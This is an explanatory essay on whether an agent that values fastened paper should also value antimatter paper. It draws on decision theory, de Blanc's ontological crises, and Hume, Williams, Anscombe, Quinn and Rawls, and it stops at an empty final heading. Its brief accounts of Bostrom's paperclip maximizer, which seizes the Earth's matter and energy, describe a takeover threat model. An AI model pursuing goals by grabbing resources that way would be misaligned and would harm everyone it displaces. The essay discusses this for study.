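# Should an agent value things that have no connection to its other goals?

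## What does the question about antimatter paperclips ask?

The antimatter paperclip case is a thought experiment about what an agent should value. An agent is anything, whether a person or a machine, that has goals and picks actions to further them. The agent in this case values sheets of paper being clipped together for its own sake, rather than for anything that tidy paper makes possible. It then learns that paper and clips could also be made of antimatter. An antimatter clip would hold antimatter paper just as well as a steel clip holds ordinary paper, but nobody could ever use one kind with the other. The question is whether the agent should care if the antimatter paper is fastened.

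Particles of ordinary matter have antiparticles with the same mass and the opposite electric charge, and antiparticles can join into antiatoms much as ordinary particles join into atoms. According to the University of Toronto Mathematics Network's *What are Antiatoms Made Of?* (1997), the properties of antimatter closely resemble those of normal matter, so an antimatter sheet should fold and tear like any other sheet. When a particle and its antiparticle meet, they destroy each other and their mass turns into energy by Einstein's formula E = mc². The Toronto page gives the example of a one-gram paper clip meeting an "antipaperclip". Their two grams of mass would release about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to run about 57,000 hundred-watt bulbs for a year. Nobody is close to trying this. Physics Today's *Are antimatter bombs for real* quotes Rolf Landua of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory,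 who estimated that more than thirty years of antimatter work there had produced perhaps ten billionths of a gram.

Annihilation makes the case slightly harder to set up than it looks. If the two kinds of paper could meet, each would threaten the other, and an agent devoted to ordinary paper would have good reason to care where the antimatter was. It might also want the antimatter as fuel, but a shapeless lump yields as much energy as a clip of the same mass, so an agent after fuel wouldn't care whether the antimatter paper was clipped together or loose. To isolate the question about fastening, the antimatter paper has to be far away, where it neither endangers the agent's own paper nor powers anything. The agent can still affect it from there, because light is the same for both kinds of matter and a radio signal could set an antimatter machine to work on antimatter sheets.

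### Why paperclips?

The paperclips come from an older thought experiment. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first describing, in 2003, an artificial general intelligence whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it became capable enough, it would turn the Earth and then stretches of space into paperclip factories. The entry explains that paperclips suit the thought experiment because they carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Antimatter paperclips suit the question for the same reason, since most people have no feelings about paperclips that could decide their answer before they have thought about it.

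Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and founded the forum, helped to write a later and more exact definition. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine values the number of clips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, so two clips that last one second are worth as much as one clip that lasts two. This machine values the clips themselves, whereas the agent in the antimatter case values paper being held together. It is unclear whether an antimatter clip would count as a clip for either of them, and for the agent it is also unclear whether antimatter paper would count as paper.

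From about 2010, a LessWrong account called Clippy posted in the forum's discussions as a paperclip maximiser that had not yet improved itself into a superintelligence and was trying to get along with humans. In the questions and answers on its page, *User:Clippy*, it answered "Are you a joke?" with a flat no, advertised a humanoid robot for hire, and tried to specify what it counted as a paperclip. Readers mostly played along. In the thread *Help me transition to human society*, one of them wondered whether metal items would be safe around the robot. Clippy stopped starting new discussions around 2011 and commented until about 2013.

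In *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, Clippy explains that an "anti-paperclip" is anything that is not a paperclip or that works against paperclips, so the term has nothing to do with antimatter. Even an ordinary paperclip counts if someone uses it to short-circuit a paperclip factory.

### Final goals and means

The agent values fastened paper for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Antimatter clips can't hold its paper or help make the clips that do, so a natural first reaction is that they are useless and the agent has no reason to care about them. But usefulness is a test for means, and the agent doesn't value fastened paper as a means.

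Yudkowsky set out the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), using "terminal value" for a final goal, something an agent values for its own sake. In his everyday example, a person wants chocolate, so they want to reach the supermarket, so they want to get into the car, so they pocket the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person takes the keys back out. They no longer want the keys because the keys had only instrumental value, which came entirely from what they would bring about.

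English blurs the difference, since people "want" to give a sister penicillin and "want" her to live. Yudkowsky therefore rebuilds it as a small decision system, in which the different quantities are separate types, like two kinds of number in a programming language that refuses to convert one into the other. The system has a list of possible outcomes and a list of possible actions. A utility function U gives each outcome a number. A conditional probability function P gives, for each action, the probability of each outcome. The expected utility of an action A is then

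EU(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A),

where the sum runs over all outcomes O, and the system picks an action for which this figure is highest. In the penicillin example the sister's living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 against 0.3.

Penicillin does not appear in U. The agent values it only because of P, its beliefs about what causes what. If the agent learns that the sister has a dangerous allergy and that the drug would cut her chance of living to 0.1, it withholds the drug, even though U has not changed. Strictly speaking, this simplest version has no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values return once we include intermediate events and notice that some state B reliably leads to a wanted state C. Aiming at B is then a shortcut,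 useful only to the extent that B does lead to C. Yudkowsky points out that someone who needs to get into a car to buy chocolate does not tear the door off with a steam shovel.

An agent can value the sister's life as a final goal and still give it up when saving her would have bad enough consequences. If saving her somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, the agent would not save her, which may seem to show that it values her life only conditionally. Yudkowsky answers that an outcome includes everything that happens, so "sister recovers, then the Earth vanishes" is a single outcome with its own (very low) utility.

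Back to the paper. If someone asks the agent what fastened paper is *for*, it has no answer, and it does not need one. U takes in an outcome and returns a number; it has no slot for what the outcome is good for in turn. If every value did need a further purpose, that purpose would need another behind it, and the chain would never reach anything the agent simply wanted. But this cuts against the complaint that antimatter clips are useless. By the agent's own standards ordinary fastened paper is useless as well, in the sense that it serves nothing further. If uselessness does not disqualify the one, it cannot by itself disqualify the other. (Nor does it count in favour of the antimatter paper. Plenty of things are useless and also worthless.)

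A subtler objection is that an agent could only care about such remote paper for the satisfaction of believing that someone had fastened it. Yudkowsky considers the same kind of argument from an imaginary philosopher, who says that a mother helps her son only for her own happiness. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, because the philosopher has switched from a claim about which outcomes she values to a claim about what drove her to act. She has to imagine her son alive to make the choice, but her goal is for him to live, not to keep imagining him. In the same way, an agent's utility function can be about paper that the agent will never see.

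Yudkowsky acknowledges some of the scheme's limits. He offers it as a sketch, not as an efficient way to make real decisions, and he thinks that human brains store their values in a jumble, without labels for the final ones. People find out which values are final by asking themselves whether they would still want X if it no longer led to Y, and they often get it wrong. The scheme also requires one function that gives a single number to every whole outcome, which is a substantial assumption about any agent with more than one final goal.

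### Three questions in one

Even with final goals and means kept apart, "should the agent care?" can still mean several things. Write *m* for the number of ordinary sheets in fastened bundles and *a* for the number of antimatter sheets in the same condition. Here are some utility functions the agent might have:

- U = *m*: only ordinary paper counts.
- U = *m* + *a*: both kinds count, sheet for sheet.
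- U = *m* + *k·a*: both kinds count, and one antimatter sheet is worth *k* ordinary ones.

All of them are well formed, and no fact about annihilation rules any of them out.

On one reading, the question asks which of these functions the agent already has. The agent came to value fastened paper in a world where all paper was made of ordinary matter, so it never had to decide whether antimatter paper counts. Perhaps "paper" always meant anything that folds and takes ink, in which case learning about antimatter only revealed more of what the agent already wanted. Or perhaps the agent valued only paper made of ordinary matter. Either way, this is a question about the scope of an existing value, and an agent that gets it wrong fails by its own standards.

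Suppose that the scope is narrow and U = *m*. One can still ask whether the agent has any reason to become one for which *a* counts too. The usual reason to take up a new goal is that it serves an existing one, but the case stipulates that antimatter paperclips do nothing for ordinary ones. Any reason would therefore have to come from something other than the agent's present goal, and it is far from clear that there is any other source.

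Or suppose that both kinds already count. The question is then how much ordinary paper the agent would leave loose to get one more antimatter bundle, which is the value of *k* in the notation above. It is also unclear whether such a number has to exist, since nothing about the two goals obviously sets an exchange rate between them.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An agent might decide that its value never covered antimatter paperclips but that it has reason to extend it to them. Or it might find that its value covered both kinds of paperclip from the start, but have no idea how to trade them off. Much confusion comes from mixing up these questions. Someone who argues that the agent should not value antimatter paperclips because it could never say how many ordinary ones they are worth is using a difficulty about weighing to settle what is worth valuing.

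### Unconnected goals can still compete

Goals with no instrumental link can still conflict, because they compete for the same resources. A bundle of antimatter paper, once it exists, neither helps nor harms any ordinary bundle, but making it takes energy that the agent could have used at home. Yudkowsky's maximiser shows that the problem is general, since it will want matter and energy for whatever it wants to build, and so will any other agent with a project of its own.

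Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy, and fastening a bundle takes 1 unit for ordinary paper and 4 for antimatter paper. (Every bundle holds the same number of sheets, so we can count bundles instead of sheets.) If U = *m* + *a*, the agent fastens only ordinary paper and gets 100, because the same energy would fasten only 25 antimatter bundles. It fastens no antimatter paper even though it values both kinds equally. If *k* = 5 instead, 25 antimatter bundles are worth 125, so the agent fastens only antimatter paper, which it can never touch, and leaves all of its own paper loose.

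The resources needed to make an antimatter paperclip depend on the facts. Making a one-gram clip out of energy would take at least the energy its mass contains, about 9 × 10¹³ joules. In practice it would take far more, because the known methods are very inefficient, as the University of Toronto Mathematics Network notes. If antimatter wire and paper already existed somewhere, making the clip would take only a signal and a little bending. In Yudkowsky's terms, discovering such materials would change P but not *k*, which is part of U.

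To remove the competition altogether, suppose the agent has a button that fastens a million sheets of distant antimatter paper, uses no resources and has no other effect. If U = *m*, pressing the button doesn't change expected utility, so the agent is indifferent. If *k* is above zero, the agent presses it. The size of *k* makes no difference here, so an agent that cannot decide is unsure whether its value covers antimatter paper or, if not, whether it has reason to extend it.

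## Does an existing value already cover the new case?

An agent that hesitates over the button may not know what it already values. To find out, it could start by defining the words for what it wants, beginning with an easy one like "paperclip". People define objects by their material, shape or function.

Take material first. Steel is mostly iron, and every iron atom has 26 protons. The matching antiatom has 26 antiprotons instead, so antimatter steel strictly contains no iron. Yet a person who calls something metal usually has its behaviour in mind, and antimatter wire should bend, shine and conduct like any other wire. Shape is no obstacle, because the loops are the same. (Shape alone lets in a great deal, such as a paperclip made of butter.)

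Defining a paperclip by its function is harder. If a paperclip is something that can hold sheets of paper together, we have to specify which paper. We can't require it to hold every kind, because a steel clip would fail on antimatter sheets and nothing would count as a paperclip. So the definition has to require either that a clip can hold ordinary paper or that it can hold at least one kind of paper.

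| A paperclip is something that... | Steel clip | Plastic clip | Antimatter clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| consists of iron atoms | yes | no | no |
| behaves like metal wire | yes | no | yes |
| has the usual loops | yes | yes | yes |
| can hold ordinary paper | yes | yes | no |
| can hold paper of some kind | yes | yes | yes |

All five definitions give the same answer for steel clips, so if an agent has only ever handled steel clips, we can't tell from its past behaviour which definition it had in mind. Its treatment of plastic clips would rule out some of them. If it rejected plastic clips, the first two definitions would remain, and if it accepted them, the last three would. In either case, the remaining definitions give different answers for antimatter.

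The same goes for "paper", which matters more to this agent than "paperclip" does.

### Clippy's attempts at a definition

Clippy, the LessWrong account that posed as a paperclip maximiser, ran into several of these difficulties. In an open thread in April 2010, a member called Rain asked whether a hundred clips that last a century are better than one that lasts a thousand centuries, and what Clippy thought of a clip the size of a planet. Clippy replied that the number of clips was what mattered. A bizarre design counted only if it could hold sheets of paper together "counterfactually", meaning it would do so if someone supplied the paper.

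For an antimatter clip, that test depends on which paper we imagine someone supplying.

Another member, h-H, had pointed out designs without the standard shape, which troubled Clippy more. It tried to find the simplest rule that would generate its existing preferences and apply it to the new designs. But any simple rule that favoured more paperclips seemed to favour using them too. Clippy began to suspect that some of the universe ought to be paper, a conclusion it found repugnant. It later reported two criteria. A clip must hold some number of sheets of standard thickness without permanently altering them, apart from creases, and its bends must not be too tight for its width.

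Someone then asked Clippy almost the same question as the antimatter one. If paper had a successor, would clips for that count, or was Clippy committed to paper as it was in about 1965? Clippy answered that paper was redundant if instruments could predict how well a clip would hold it, and thought this answered most of the other questions too. It doesn't answer the question about a successor, because somebody still has to set the instruments for a particular kind of paper.

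In another exchange, a member called JGWeissman asked about an object that could hold many sheets together but was made of plastic. Clippy replied, "If it's plastic, it's not a paperclip." Asked what was so special about metal, it said only that the answer would take a thorough analysis of the questioner's values. But when someone proposed counting as metal any element with more than one proton in its nucleus, Clippy objected that helium has two and lacks metallic properties. If having metallic properties is the test, antimatter steel is a metal, and it could take the right bends and hold sheets of the right thickness. So Clippy's criteria, read literally, include antimatter clips. I doubt the literal reading matters much, since nobody wrote those criteria with antimatter in mind.

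A more scientific definition would not necessarily help. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* considers a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. This goal seems much more precise than "paperclips", but the machine's representation of a carbon atom may change as it learns. If the machine discovers anticarbon, it has to decide whether anticarbon counts as carbon, and the definition doesn't settle the question.

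### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent may define its goal in terms of one model of the world and then get a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the model an ontology and the resulting problem an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent that uses classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear in the model at all. Its utility function takes states of the old model as inputs, so it can't evaluate states of the new one.

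One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this because the builders of an agent want it to change the world, and readings are only a proxy for that. (An agent built this way to fasten paper might be content with a picture of fastened paper.)

His own method translates the new states into old ones. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The translation φ takes each state s of the new model and gives a probability for each state r of the old one. The new utility of s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

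U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U₀(r).

De Blanc chooses the translation φ that makes the two models as interchangeable as possible. He also needs a translation ψ in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action would do, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also agree.

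He measures the disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as the second becomes a worse stand-in for the first. Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities for where action x leads, and A the table of probabilities for what the sensors show in each state. The method picks φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

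(The formula printed in the paper has an extra translation in both sensor terms, which would make the tables the wrong size. The version here follows his description in words.)

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. Here is the best translation that his program found in ten runs, with the new squares across the top:

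| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave utility 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the rest. The translated goal gives 1 to the fifth square and 0 to the rest, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the translated goal would give 1 to the new second square and 0.503 to the middle square, even though the original goal used only 0 and 1.

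De Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the new middle square comes back as itself with probability only 0.276. He also acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and computationally impractical for large models.

### Is the choice of translation a choice of values?

De Blanc doesn't discuss antimatter, but a toy version of the paper case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the old model has two states for a sheet, loose (worth 0) and fastened (worth 1), and two actions, clip and unclip. The new model has four states, because a sheet may be loose or fastened and ordinary or antimatter. The agent can work on antimatter sheets through a remote machine, and its camera shows whether a sheet is fastened but not which kind it is. The best translation maps both fastened states to "fastened". Its mismatch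 is 8 bits, because the old model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of sheet, but no other translation has a smaller mismatch. Fastened antimatter paper gets a utility of 1, so *k* = 1.

Suppose instead that the old model has a third state for things out of reach. These things are worth 0, never respond to the agent's actions and never show up on camera. Suppose also that the new model includes only what the agent can do with its own hands, so antimatter sheets don't respond or show up either. The best translation then maps all antimatter paper, loose or fastened, to the "out of reach" state, and *k* = 0.

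The agent likes fastened paper equally in both versions. The difference comes from which actions and states the modeller chose to include. I think this shows that we can't use the method to find out what the agent *really* valued. It matches states by how well they predict each other, and an agent can care about only one of two things that are predictively alike.

Picking a translation is, in effect, picking values. Two agents with the same old goal and different translations will act differently at the button because they rank the outcomes differently. But it matters when the translation is picked. De Blanc imagines programmers who translate the utility function into every model the agent might come to accept before they turn the agent on. When such an agent hears about antimatter, it only looks up what it already values, and the question of scope has a definite answer even if nobody had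 worked it out before. If an agent has no such procedure, and no settled disposition to extend its goal one way rather than another, whatever it decides will be partly an addition to its values.

The discovery of antimatter is also a mild crisis by de Blanc's standards. The agent's own paper is still there in the new model, and it is clear how to value it. The agent has learned of states that its utility function never covered. At the end of his article, de Blanc suggests a variant that fits this case better, in which the agent has a single model with utilities for only some states and generalises to the rest. He leaves open how it should do that.

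### Rescuing a value

A different proposal comes from *Rescuing the utility function*, an unsigned article on the reference site Arbital. It is apparently by Yudkowsky, since a reader's comment credits it to him. The article proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default we should feel about Y as we felt about X. In the article's example, people who value warmth for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair because the universe contains only particles and no warmth, or they might conclude that warmth was there all along and consists of this motion. The article favors the second reaction.

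The article offers this as advice, not as something logic requires. A confused person who wants only to become consistent could either erase every feeling about warmth or transfer those feelings to moving particles, since both results are consistent. The advice relies instead on intuitions the confused person still has, and on the thought that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing because the world is made of parts.

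The rule works for ordinary paper. If the agent learns that its sheets consist of cellulose, and the cellulose of atoms, it should still want them fastened. Antimatter paper is different, because the agent has learned that something else resembles its paper, not that its paper consists of antimatter. Arbital describes a closer case, in which people had treated the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers as one valuable warmth. When they find that the two are physically different, they may keep valuing both or come to feel differently about one of them, and the article doesn't say which. But they had valued both kinds before the discovery, whereas the agent has no history with antimatter paper.

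The proposal does help when a value has been defined using a mistaken theory. Suppose that people had believed the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and had concluded that caloric was the valuable thing. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to how they felt about warmth before the theory, rather than look for the most similar fluid. Similarly, an agent may have written "paper consists of protons, neutrons and electrons" into its definition only because it thought that everything did. That clause summarized the agent's physics, so it has less claim to be part of the value than a clause the agent added to exclude something. Dropping it doesn't show that antimatter paper counts, but it removes one bad reason for saying that it doesn't.

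### What the agent's samples can settle

Perhaps the agent's definitions matter less than the actual sheets it has dealt with. The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended a similar view about words in the 1970s with his Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is a planet like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical make-up that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Putnam argues that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because people on each planet used the word for the liquid around them and anything that was the same liquid, even though they couldn't yet say what made it the same.

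If an agent's values work like this, "paper" covers whatever is the same kind of thing as the sheets it learned from. Those sheets were all ordinary matter, but whether that excludes antimatter paper depends on what "the same kind" means. XYZ differs from water in its chemistry, whereas antimatter water would have the same arrangement of atoms with the charges swapped. One could call that the same liquid or a different one, and we couldn't settle the question by looking at more ordinary samples, because they all share both the arrangement and the charges. Paper is also something people make for a purpose, and we often let the material of such things vary, as when we count a plastic paperclip as a paperclip.

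A value can also differ from the word used to describe it. Suppose linguists established that "paper" refers only to ordinary matter. The agent could accept this and still find that it liked fastened sheets for their tidy edges, which antimatter sheets have too. Its existing value would then already cover antimatter sheets, though it would need a new word to describe what it values.

### Could physics make antimatter paper bad?

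In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Derik K uses physics to argue that the suffering of a person made of antimatter would be good and their happiness would be bad. The post is apparently a joke, since it states its confidence as "physical certainty" and ends with the reassurance that the joy of electrons outweighs the suffering of positrons, their antiparticles. Still, the argument has a clear structure, and its error is instructive.

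It starts from a symmetry of known physics. Let h be a complete history of the world. C swaps every particle for its antiparticle, P replaces left with right as in a mirror, and T reverses the order of events. If the laws of physics allow h, they also allow CPT h, the history that results from all three changes together. Derik K supposes that value respects this symmetry, and adds a claim about mirrors and another about time:

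- U(CPT h) = U(h)
- U(P h) = U(h)
- U(T h) = −U(h)

Let g be the history PT h. The last two premises give U(g) = −U(h). Swapping matter for antimatter in g gives CPT h, which has utility U(h) by the first premise. So U(C g) = −U(g), and since every history can be written as PT h for some h, the swap always reverses the sign of a history's utility. If we applied this to fastened paper, we would get *k* = −1, and the agent would have reason to send someone to unclip the antimatter bundles.

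The derivation is valid, but its premise about time is the weakest. Derik K supports this premise by imagining a happy person who produces one unit of utility per second. If time slows to half speed, they produce half a unit per second, and if it stops, they produce none. If time runs backwards, the rate should, by smoothness, become negative, as momentum does.

But smoothness doesn't require happiness to count as negative when time runs backwards. A moving ball's kinetic energy, ½mv², also falls smoothly to zero as the ball slows down, yet it is positive again when the ball moves backwards. Some physical quantities change sign under time reversal and others don't, so we need a reason to group happiness with momentum rather than energy. The slowing argument also confuses a rate with a total. At half speed, a happy hour yields half as much happiness per second but takes two hours, so the total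 is the same. This is true however slowly we run the hour, so the total doesn't approach zero as the hour slows down.

Also, a reversed life may not be a bad one. If a person's sense of before and after comes from their memories, a reversed history may contain the same experiences, with only our labels for earlier and later swapped. I'm not sure this is right, but the claim that a reversed life is bad needs more support than an analogy with electric current.

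The time premise is false for paper. A film of a fastened bundle shows a fastened bundle whether we run it forward or backward, and reversing it doesn't change the number of sheets or how long they stay fastened. So U(T h) = U(h). If we keep the other two premises, the same derivation gives U(C g) = U(g), which means antimatter paper counts as much as ordinary paper.

If value had to respect the symmetries of physics, that would settle the question of scope. Derik K thinks it must, because it would be strange for two systems to behave alike in every physical way and yet differ morally. This argument is somewhat persuasive for people, though it counts against the post's own conclusion, because an antimatter person would laugh and wince much as we do. It is less persuasive for an agent with an arbitrary taste for paper. If U = *m*, the first premise fails, because swapping matter for antimatter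 turns paper that counts into paper that doesn't. The agent hasn't made a mistake about physics, which determines what histories are possible but not how to rank them. To call its preference a mistake, we would need to show that a rational agent can't draw the boundary of a value there.

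## Can it be irrational to value something, or to stop valuing it at an arbitrary boundary?

An agent with the utility function U = *m* is odd in two ways: it values fastened paper for its own sake, and its concern doesn't extend to antimatter. If a final goal can never be irrational, its boundary can't be either, because the boundary is part of the goal. So it makes sense to ask whether valuing fastened paper can be irrational before asking whether excluding antimatter can be.

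### Hume on what reason can't do

The classic defence of such an agent is David Hume's. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he denies that reason can ever oppose a passion, his word for any desire or emotion. He argues that we use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to find out what causes what, but that neither activity moves anyone by itself. A merchant totals his accounts to learn what will pay his debts, and the total wouldn't matter to him if the debts didn't. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move a person who is indifferent to both. Reason can't oppose a passion, on this view, because only an impulse can hold back another impulse, and reason alone produces none.

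Hume also argues that a passion can't conflict with the truth because it doesn't represent anything. He compares being angry to being thirsty or more than five feet tall. This argument is harder to accept, since people are usually angry *about* something, and an agent that wants its paper fastened has some idea of how the paper should be. But an idea of how things should be isn't false just because things are different, so Hume may be right that passions can't conflict with the truth, even if they do represent something.

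Hume thinks a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It can rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person can choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thinks the judgement is at fault, not the passion. He says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease. In Yudkowsky's decision system, both mistakes of judgement belong to P, the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to.

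Suppose the agent doesn't clip antimatter paper because it mistakenly thinks antimatter wire is too brittle to bend. Its indifference might end once someone corrects it, just as Hume's longing for a fruit ends when he learns that it tastes bad. But if the agent knows all about antimatter wire and still doesn't care, Hume would not call its indifference irrational.

He can also explain why people might want to complain anyway. Some desires are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason, which also involves little feeling. His examples include benevolence, kindness to children and a general appetite for good. A person who finds it unreasonable to fasten one kind of paper and ignore the other may just have a calm liking for even-handedness that the agent lacks.

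### Williams on reasons and motives

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the moral philosopher Bernard Williams offers a version of Hume's view in which a desire doesn't always give its owner a reason to satisfy it. He calls everything that can move an agent its "subjective motivational set", or S, which includes desires, loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction. An agent has an internal reason to do something only if some element of S supports doing it and that support doesn't depend on a false belief. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to pour it, although he acts rationally given what he believes.

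Williams thinks deliberation does much more than find means to ends. A person might work out how to fit two aims into one day, or decide what would make an evening entertaining. They might also imagine an outcome so concretely that they start or stop wanting it. Deliberation can therefore add motivations to a person's existing set, S, or remove them, but it always begins from what is already in S.

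An external reason would apply to an agent whatever S contained. In Williams's example, from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain what someone does when they act on it. The family's supposed reason would apply to Owen even while he is unmoved, so by itself it can't explain anything he does. He would first have to believe that he had the reason, and that belief would have to give him a new motive.

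A rousing speech might make Owen want to enlist, but it wouldn't show that he had been irrational. His family needs the stronger claim that he would come to want to enlist if he deliberated correctly, whatever he wanted before. Williams replies that Owen has no existing motive from which deliberation could lead him to want to enlist. If he did have one, his reason to enlist would already be internal. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way to say something else, and that using them to suggest someone is irrational is "bluff".

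Williams still lets us call people cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and we could call the agent with U = *m* parochial. But nothing in its motives would lead it to care about antimatter paper, so it has no internal reason to press the free button that fastens a million antimatter sheets. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, draws the same consequence for people: someone who doesn't want to give to charity, and couldn't come to want to by deliberating, has no reason to give, moral or otherwise.

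Many philosophers find this hard to swallow. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant held that knowing an action to be right is enough to give a person a reason to do it. Much depends on what "deliberating correctly" includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several philosophers who tie reasons to what an agent would want under better conditions but disagree about the conditions. Williams asks for faultless deliberation from existing motives, Christine Korsgaard for practical rationality and John McDowell for ideal virtue. McDowell's condition wouldn't obviously help antimatter paper, since an ideally virtuous agent would probably lose interest in fastening paper of any kind. (Even the shape of Williams's argument is in dispute. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* defends a new reading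 on the grounds that most of his readers have misunderstood him.)

Williams also admits that there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. Suppose the agent's S includes a faint liking for neat edges alongside the paper goal. The agent might picture a stack of antimatter sheets with the corners aligned and find that it wants them clipped. On his theory, it is unclear whether the agent had a reason to clip them before it pictured them. Williams regards this vagueness as a merit of the theory, because practical reasoning itself is vague here.

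### Saucers of mud and radios

Hume and Williams assume that the agent wants its paper fastened. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe questions whether anything at all can be the object of a want. She suggests telling somebody that you want a saucer of mud, but not *for* anything. Unless the listener thinks you are being foolish or doing philosophy, they will try to find out what you see in it. You might see it as a symbol, find something delightful about it, or want to have something of your own.

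In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling describes Anscombe's view in terms of a series of questions. We ask someone "Why do you want that?", get an answer, and then ask why they want *that*. Eventually the series must reach an answer that shows the thing to be desirable, and it makes no sense to go on asking. *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes Anscombe's further requirement that the feature which attracts the person must really be "one of the many forms of good". The person may be wrong to think that a saucer of mud has this feature, but they can't make a feature a form of good just by liking it.

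If Anscombe is right, we can't make sense of a person as desiring the mud at all if they see nothing good in it. So this isn't quite a charge of irrationality.

"I want a saucer of mud" is puzzling partly because we don't know whether the speaker hopes to own the mud, look at it or eat it. "I want someone to bring me a saucer of mud" is much clearer. The paper agent's goal is clearer still, since we could check sheet by sheet whether it has what it wants. Anscombe also wants to know what the agent sees in fastened paper. A person could easily reply that fastened paper is tidy, but a machine that computes *m* and picks whichever action makes it largest may have no reply.

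Warren Quinn described an agent of that sort in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). A man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or even noise, or as a means to anything else. Quinn thinks this disposition explains why the man turns on radios but gives him no reason at all to do so. He argues that desires therefore can't give people reasons merely by disposing them to act. If desires give reasons at all, it is because they involve seeing something as good.

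A defender of Hume could object that Quinn's man is too simple. He doesn't save up for radios, worry about power cuts or feel pleased when he hears of a distant town where all the radios are playing. If we add these traits, he looks much more like someone with a strange passion than someone with a twitch. The paper agent already has some of them, since it plans, compares outcomes and will make sacrifices now for more fastened paper later. Quinn could reply that planning only adds more dispositions to the one he found inadequate. It is hard to see what would settle whether a sufficiently rich set of dispositions just *is* a desire, as Hume's defender would say, or whether a desire also requires seeing its object as worth having, as Quinn would say.

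Neither Anscombe nor Quinn gives the agent an easy reason to include antimatter. If the agent sees nothing good in fastened paper, its goal gives it no reason to fasten any paper, antimatter or not. If it does see something good in fastened paper, such as tidiness, fastened antimatter paper is tidy too. But finding one thing good in some respect doesn't oblige anyone to want everything else that is good in that respect. A person can love a novel for its wit without wanting to read every witty novel.

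### The man who counts grass

John Rawls is more accepting of odd ends in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines an intelligent man who supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in geometrically shaped areas such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls supposes that we would first look for another explanation, perhaps that the man is neurotic and took up counting because he feared company. But if it is simply the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, Rawls accepts that his good lies in counting grass.

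This follows from how Rawls defines a person's good. A person's good is what they would get from the plan of life they would choose if they thought carefully and knew the relevant facts, and the definition doesn't limit what the plan may be for. A plan can be good *for* someone and have no value to anybody else, so Rawls isn't claiming that grass-counting is a fine activity or that others should pay for it.

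Rawls's grass-counter already has a boundary, since he counts the grass in lawns and park squares but presumably not on ragged verges. Most readers find the counting strange but don't think about the verges he skips. By Rawls's standard, an agent that fastens only ordinary paper is in much the same position, assuming it can have a good at all. Its boundary would matter only if the agent would drop it after careful thought.

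### Possible agents and mistaken agents

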